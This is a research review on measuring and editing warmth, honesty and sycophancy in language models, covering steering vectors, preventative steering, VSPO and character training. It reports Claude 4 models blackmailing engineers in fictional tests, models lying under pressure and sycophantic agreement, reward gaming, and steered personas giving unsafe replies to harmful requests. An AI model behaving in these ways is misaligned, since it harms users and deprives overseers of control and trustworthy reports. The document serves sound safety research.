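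Some of their results do count against uniform warmth. They also trained adaptive models on replies whose tone suited the subject, direct for maths, for example, and firm when the user was wrong. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models were less honest than the adaptive ones in all six comparisons. With 4,803 training examples chosen to match the tests, the warm models scored 27% against the adaptive models' 42% in Llama, 22% against 51% in Qwen, and 55% against 62% in DeepSeek. MASK has only 125 questions, so the DeepSeek gap could be chance, but the other two gaps are large.

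The same team tested the GPT-2 warmth measure against human judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. The measure matched the human choice 31% of the time, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, while Gemini-2.5-Flash matched it 80% of the time. A text can sound like it came from a close friend without showing much understanding of the user.

### Represented emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

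The resulting vectors responded to situations that never name the emotion. When a user reported taking a painkiller, for example, changing only the number of milligrams changed the readings. The "loving" vector was active just before the reply in all 12 test scenarios, including ones about a stolen promotion and a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues think this fits a tendency to reply with empathy.

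Some of the evidence that these vectors encode emotion concepts is weaker than it looks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Averaging these vectors was enough to identify emotions on new topics, even when the stories avoided the emotion word. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many words that often appear near "desperate". Directions made from the stories were 6 to 28 points more accurate than the vectors for the emotion words alone, but much of the information was already in the words. The painkiller test is harder to explain this way, because only a number changes.

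Steering provides separate evidence. Sofroniew's team had Claude choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens describing an activity raised its score by 212 on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If Claude had previously chosen the activity over another half the time, those changes correspond to choosing it about 77% and 15% of the time. Since the team added the vectors to the activity's description, the "blissful" vector may have made the activity seem pleasant rather than put Claude in a blissful state.

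Researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activations. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, and the model can retrieve someone's emotion by attending to earlier tokens. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the later results, which show that the model also has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. A probe for sadness could therefore be detecting the user's sadness or the Assistant character's, depending on how researchers built it.

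Concern for the user would need more than either representation. The model would have to use what it represents about the user's situation to choose a reply that serves their interests, even when an agreeable reply would please them more. None of the emotion vectors measures this by itself.

### Where the link between warmth and error comes from

Anything that connects warmth to error inside a model got there through training, so training data and internal structure can both explain the connection. It is more useful to ask whether the original model already had the connection or acquired it from the warm examples.

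The best evidence that the connection existed before fine-tuning comes from prompts. When Ibrahim's team gave three of the original models a system prompt asking for warmth, errors often rose, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. No weights changed, so the models must already have had some tendency to be less accurate when playing a supportive friend. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence how often Claude is sycophantic, which is direct evidence of an internal link in one model. But emotion is different from friendly style, and no one has shown that the same link causes the errors in Ibrahim's models.

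Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to associate warmth with softening the truth from human text, because people often soften the truth to be kind. Alternatively, human raters may reward warm answers over correct ones during later training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that ratings are the main source of sycophancy. It projected training examples onto sycophancy vectors and found that supervised examples and preference data were about equally sycophantic per example. Preference data scored higher only for OLMo 3. However, if the vectors also respond to friendly phrasing, this method would count harmless warmth as sycophancy.

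Steering could help show whether the link between warmth and errors already exists in the original model or comes from fine-tuning. Researchers would extract a warmth direction from replies in which warm and cold ones are correct equally often. They would add it to the original model and count errors on plain questions and on questions that include a false belief. If both kinds of error rose more than they did with random directions of equal length, the link would already exist in the original model. If errors rose only on questions with a false belief, the original model's link would be between warmth and yielding to false beliefs, and the extra errors on plain questions would probably come from fine-tuning.

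In the table below, "no experiment" means that nobody appears to have published such a test.

| Test | Honesty | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | **Partly.** Probes detect truth and lies told on request, but do much worse on trained liars. | **Partly.** Probes detect emotion concepts, though word associations explain some of this. *No experiment* on concern for the user. |
| Sufficient | **Yes, for some parts.** Shifting selected heads makes answers more truthful, and steering changes sycophantic agreement. | **Yes, for some parts.** Steering changes compassion scores and emotion-related preferences. *No experiment* on concern for the user. |
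| Necessary | **No, for a persona's false answers.** They mostly survive the removal of truth directions. *No experiment* on default honesty in open conversation. | *No experiment* that removes a candidate site from a model that is warm by default. |
| Selective | **Partly.** Steering can separate false agreement from praise, but hallucination neurons also affect compliance. | **Poor for agreeableness**, whose vector also changes other traits. *No experiment* on factual accuracy under balanced warmth steering. |
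| Stable | **Poor for deception.** Probes that work on prompted lies lose much of their accuracy on trained liars. | **Partly.** Emotion vectors work across topics. *No experiment* that follows one warmth direction through long conversations. |

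## What the evidence implies for editing character

Research on factual knowledge gave an early reason to doubt that developers can make a model less sycophantic by finding and changing the part that produces sycophancy. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an older open model, could complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name until the model can no longer give the answer. The method then restores the original activations a few layers at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They also rewrote each fact in different layers with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP matrix.

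The location where tracing found a fact was a poor guide to where editing it would work. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages slightly overstate the case. ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and models. Even when they redesigned the edit to resemble tracing, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

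The result is less surprising given that an edit can override a fact without changing the place that stores it. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the logit for "France". If an edit in layer 6 causes later layers to add 8 to the logit for "Italy", the model will answer "Italy" even though layer 15 still adds 3 to "France".

### Editing truthfulness at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a behavioural trait. They used the method from *Inference-Time Intervention*, which chooses attention heads by how well a probe can predict truthfulness from their activations. They tested it on Alpaca-7B, an older model with 1,024 heads. Shifting the activations of the 16 heads with the best probes made answers more truthful, while shifting those of 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

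That comparison favours the chosen heads, because the same activations determine both which heads to shift and how to shift them. A head that barely distinguishes true from false answers gives a noisy vector, so shifting it does little. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using a rank-1 adapter restricted to those heads. Edits at the 16 chosen heads then worked about as well as the same training without the restriction, but edits at random heads were often just as good. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, though none of those five had an accurate probe.

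This makes successful steering weaker evidence of location. The same is true of Izawa's steering results, because the team took each head's steering vector from the same activations it used to rank the heads. It doesn't undermine the team's experiments that set heads to zero, because those test whether the model needs the heads.

Choosing a good location may do more to reduce an edit's side effects than to make the edit work. Wang and Veitch measured whether answers were truthful and informative, but not whether the edits changed humour or refusals. In Izawa's experiments, coherent text was much funnier when three attention heads were steered than when the whole residual stream was.

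### What each kind of edit changes

Most of the methods covered so far act while the model is running or change its weights directly, but preventative steering acts during fine-tuning. The developer adds the direction for an *unwanted* trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards, so the finished model has less of the trait than it would otherwise have learned. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sycophancy and hallucination in three open models.

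| Method | What it changes | How long it lasts | What it needs | A known side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | The residual stream, by the same amount for every token | While the vector is on | Contrasting replies | Izawa and colleagues saw coherence fall from 78 to 46 in one humorous reply |
| Capping | The stream, but only where a reading is too low | While the cap is on | An axis and a threshold | Lu and colleagues saw no overall fall on four benchmarks, but the axis mixes many traits |
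| Steering a few heads | The outputs of about three heads | While the vectors are on | A score for every head | In Izawa's models, the same heads serve several traits |
| Sparse neuron edits | About 1,400 neurons | While the edit is on | 1,000 pairs of prompts per trait | *DPN-LE* reports losses of 5 to 10 points in maths |
| Masks | Up to 60% of the weights, which become zero | Until someone restores the weights | 128 short texts per persona | Ye and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.44 with the unpruned model's activations |
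| Preventative steering | The weights, through fine-tuning | Until further training | A vector and a training run | Tang and colleagues saw successful attacks on Llama rise from 8.2% to 11.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The weights | Until further training | Training examples | Ibrahim's warm models made 7.4 points more errors |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the methods, because each study used its own models, traits and intervention strengths. Nobody appears to have run all seven methods on one model and compared their side effects when each changes the trait by the same amount.

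How long an edit lasts depends partly on how developers implement it. A constant vector is the same for every token, so a developer can store it in the model as a bias term, and anyone who copies the weights will copy it too. A cap depends on the current activation, so it needs extra code that runs with the model, and a company that publishes its weights can't make other people keep that code.

### Why adding a trait in training can keep it out

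Preventative steering adds the trait direction, scaled by a strength ε, to the activations during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the vector as a constant "dose" of the trait, which removes the training pressure to encode the trait in the weights.

A model with a single number shows how this could work. Let h be the model's own reading along an evil direction, starting at 1, and suppose that the harmful training text calls for a reading of 5. If the loss is

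$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + \epsilon - 5)^2$$

then training pushes h by an amount proportional to 5 − h − ε:

| ε | Loss at the start | Push on h | h after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Without the vector, training makes the model evil. At ε = 4, the vector supplies as much evil as the training text requires, so training leaves h unchanged. At ε = 6, the vector supplies too much, and training lowers h to compensate. When the developer then removes the vector, the model is less evil than it was before fine-tuning.

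*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary training on evil replies raised the model's reading along the evil direction by 5.7, while training with the vector lowered it by 7.0. The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and at ε = 2 it was higher than with no vector. But the evil score after training kept falling as ε increased, from 91.7 without the vector to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9.

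The main explanation can't be that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present. If it were, any vector should work as a cue, but a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil behaviour in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

The one-number model is still too simple, because a real model can learn the trait in other ways. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal along the evil direction, without adding a vector, the evil score still reached 89.6, compared with 90.0 normally. Nadaf's attempt to stop weight updates from writing along persona directions failed in a similar way. When Grant and colleagues added the vector, deleting the same part of the signal weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it.

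A measurement along the trait direction can nevertheless help predict which vector will work. Before any training, Grant and colleagues checked whether adding a vector reversed the push towards a trait. They correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but the sycophancy vector wouldn't protect against evil. The measurement isn't fully reliable, since the hallucination vector strongly reversed the push but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

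### What else the model fails to learn

Grant and colleagues tested whether preventative steering is selective by rewriting the evil training replies in capital letters. A selective method would let the model learn the capitals but not the evil. At ε = 2, the evil score was 37.5 instead of 91.9, and the share of text in capitals was 50.8% instead of 99.4%. These are reductions of 54.4 and 48.6 points, so the vector blocked the harmless habit nearly as much as the harmful one.

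Inoculation prompting, an alternative to the vector, adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals. With the strengths of the two methods matched on capitals, inoculation prompting reduced evil slightly more than the vector did, to 31.5. In Llama-3.1-8B it did far better, with an evil score of 0.9 against the vector's 55.8. But when the model was already evil before training, the vector lowered the score by 61 points relative to training without protection, while the prompts lowered it by less than one.

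Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found that preventative steering preserved more newly learned facts than constant steering. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, which also made it hallucinate more. Constant steering brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and kept accuracy at 79%.

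Tang and colleagues got weaker suppression. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy scores in their three models were still 28 to 76, and hallucination scores were 70 to 95. They steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain some of the difference.

They also measured how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded. With the hallucination vector, the rate fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably raised the rate in the first place, so the vector may mostly have prevented that increase. With the sycophancy vector, two safety tests gave different results. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate stayed at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed in any of these runs, so checking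 only those would have missed the changes in safety. Each setting was a single training run, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise.

### Directions inside reinforcement learning

Vector-steered policy optimization, or VSPO, uses a *wanted* direction during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, designed it for a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common version has the model answer each question several times and gives every answer a relative score:

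$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r_g is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If a sycophantic model agrees with the user in every answer, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing.

VSPO generates the answers in a group at different steering strengths β, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward is

$$r = r_0 + \lambda\beta$$

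where r₀ is the reward for a correct answer and λ sets how much the wanted behaviour counts. Suppose that λ = 1, and that only the answer with the strongest push towards independence is correct. The five rewards are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 1.3, so the relative scores are −0.88, −0.61, −0.35, −0.09 and 1.93. Training then changes the unsteered model to make the last answer more likely, and nobody needs to steer the finished model.

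VSPO and preventative steering push in opposite directions because the vector changes the training text only in VSPO. Preventative steering uses fixed text, and the vector supplies a trait that the weights would otherwise have to learn. In VSPO, the model writes the text while the vector is applied, then learns to write that way without it.

VSPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2% on questions that included a misleading claim from the user, more than any of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. However, the user's claim was always wrong in this test, so a model could improve just by rejecting whatever the user claimed. Another weakness is that the reward is based on how strongly the vector steered the model, not on whether the answer shows the behaviour, so training with a poor vector would reward the wrong thing. The team acknowledges this dependence on the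 vector's quality.

### One persona, installed in two ways

A prompt and a steering vector can give a model the same apparent personality but very different safety problems. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, built 25 personas from Big Five traits. They installed each one with a system prompt of about 50 words, and separately by adding trait vectors in about a quarter of the model's layers. They then sent harmful requests and counted unsafe replies:

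| Model | Average unsafe replies, prompted | Average unsafe replies, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

The most surprising case is a highly conscientious and agreeable persona in Llama. The model gave unsafe replies 3.8% of the time when a prompt induced the persona and 81.8% when steering did, even after Li and colleagues matched how strongly the two versions showed the persona on harmless questions. The unsafe replies at the main steering strength were coherent, so the model hadn't simply broken down.

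A likely reason is that the conscientiousness direction in Llama points partly away from the direction for refusing requests, so the vector, which only shifts activations, shifts them away from refusal. A prompt, by contrast, describes someone who follows rules, and the model can infer that such a person would refuse.

At a quarter of the usual strength, the ranking of personas from safest to most dangerous was still nearly the reverse of the ranking under prompting, with a correlation of −0.90. But this is weak evidence because the ranking covers only five personas, for which a correlation of that size gives the reported p-value of 0.037.

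The low rates of unsafe replies from Gemma and Qwen may also be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Every steered persona in Gemma gave unsafe replies between 9.5% and 11.7% of the time, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of robust safety. But each trait vector had a length of one, and activations are much longer in some models than in others, so the same steering could be strong in Llama and negligible in Gemma. Either way, a developer can't use safety tests of a prompted persona to approve a steered one.

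### Training a whole character

Developers can also try to change character through training data, without choosing which internal components to edit. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples.

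A much smaller dataset achieved the same result using conversations in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the replies was crucial. When Claude had not rewritten them to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour was 19%.

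Kutasov and colleagues think that the original training had too few examples of an AI acting on its own, so the model fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. Training on both documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The team trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two differed on questions close to the documents, but after reasoning training they were about equally well behaved in realistic chats and agent tasks. OpenAI used different documents from Anthropic and followed them with training in maths and coding. Anthropic's later training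 targeted harmless behaviour, which could have reinforced what the documents taught, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These remarks come from the company with the best-known success, and they suggest that the results on blackmail are not typical. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of current AIs' misbehaviour to rewards for tasks that are hard to grade, and argues that character training and inoculation prompting haven't overcome it in practice.

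Benchmarks can hide this problem. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude found training fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure without loss of capability. The fixes improved scores on the benchmarks Claude targeted, but that isn't enough. In the early blackmail experiments, training on near-copies of a test improved the test score without improving results on held-out audits.

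Local edits also generalize poorly, so training's poor generalization is not a reason to prefer them. Trait directions change when the model plays another character, and Frising and Balcells found that a description in the prompt could override their extraversion vector. Training can also teach a model when to behave differently, whereas a constant vector pushes it in the same direction whether the user is right or wrong.

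### Less sycophancy, the same warmth

Suppose a developer has a friendly assistant that too often agrees with false claims. The developer wants it to correct users more often while staying just as kind. Each step in this invented example responds to a problem that researchers have encountered.

The choice of examples determines what the direction means. With g again standing for agreement and t for the claim being true, sycophantic agreement is g − t, and correcting a false claim is −g − t. If the developer subtracts the average for corrections from the average for sycophantic replies, the result is

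$$(g - t) - (-g - t) = 2g$$

This is a direction for agreement of every kind, so steering against it would make the model contradict users who are right. The developer should therefore add replies that agree with true claims, g + t, to the comparison group. If that group has equal numbers of both kinds of reply, it averages zero and the difference is g − t, which is specific to sycophantic agreement. Half the replies in every group should be warm and half cool, so that warmth cancels out.

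#### Site and strength

The developer should choose where to intervene by testing interventions at different sites rather than by probe accuracy. In Jain's work on Gemma, the layer where the kinds of sycophancy were easiest to distinguish was a poor place to intervene. A reasonable search would cover several middle layers and a few sets of attention heads, with random heads and random directions for comparison. The final test should use different questions from the search.

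A ceiling on the sycophancy reading is a better first attempt than constant subtraction, because it leaves a reply alone unless the reading is too high. A lower ceiling is a stronger edit. The developer sets the pass mark before seeing any results, for example that agreement with false claims must fall by at least half, and that no other score may fall by more than 3 points. The results might look like this:

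| Ceiling | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims | Warmth | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 95% | 78 | 92 |
| High | 28% | 94% | 77 | 92 |
| Medium | 17% | 92% | 75 | 90 |
| Low | 9% | 81% | 64 | 84 |

Only the medium ceiling passes. The low ceiling cuts sycophancy most, but it also makes the model colder and causes it to start rejecting true claims. Checking a small tolerance takes a lot of data. If warmth scores have a standard deviation of 20 and each setting has 400 replies, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a 3-point fall is only just detectable.

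The warmth score can also mislead, because a judge may rate any correction as less warm than agreement, however kindly the model phrases it. The developer should measure warmth separately in conversations with nothing to correct, such as one where a user describes a good day. Human raters should also compare kind corrections with blunt ones.

#### Other traits and contexts

The developer would next need to test the medium ceiling's effect on humour, factual accuracy, willingness to admit ignorance, and refusals. This requires at least two safety benchmarks, since Tang and colleagues found that the same edit can move their scores in opposite directions. The developer should also check that the model still shows concern for the user, for instance when someone plans to stop taking prescribed tablets.

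The developer then needs to ask the model the same questions under system prompts that give it other personas, such as a gruff mechanic, a devoted fan and a nurse. If the ceiling works only for the default Assistant, the developer can try extracting a separate direction for each persona, but this won't cover characters that users invent.

Long conversations need their own test. A simulated user could repeat a false claim over 20 turns, first casually, then with sadness, and finally with anger. The developer would compare the model's replies in the first five turns with those in the last five. Tasks with tools also need testing. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) points out that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely in single-turn chat, although many of the models now work as agents. An agent that accepts a user's wrong diagnosis of a bug may spend an hour fixing the wrong file.

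#### What would count as failure

Each of these results should stop the developer from using the edit:

- A random direction, limited in the same way, reduces sycophancy about as much.
- Agreement with true claims falls by more than 3 points.
- Warmth falls in conversations where there is nothing to correct.
- Unsafe replies increase on any of the safety tests.
- Sycophancy returns under another persona or by the end of a long conversation.

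The developer should also try a system prompt that asks the model to be kind but correct mistakes. If the prompt does as well as the edit on all the tests, there is no reason to edit the model's internals.

If the ceiling passes the tests and outperforms the prompt, the developer could use the same direction in VSPO to make the change last without extra code. The training questions should include as many true claims as false ones, so that the model can't earn rewards simply by disagreeing. The trained model then has to pass every test again, because training could change traits that the ceiling didn't affect.
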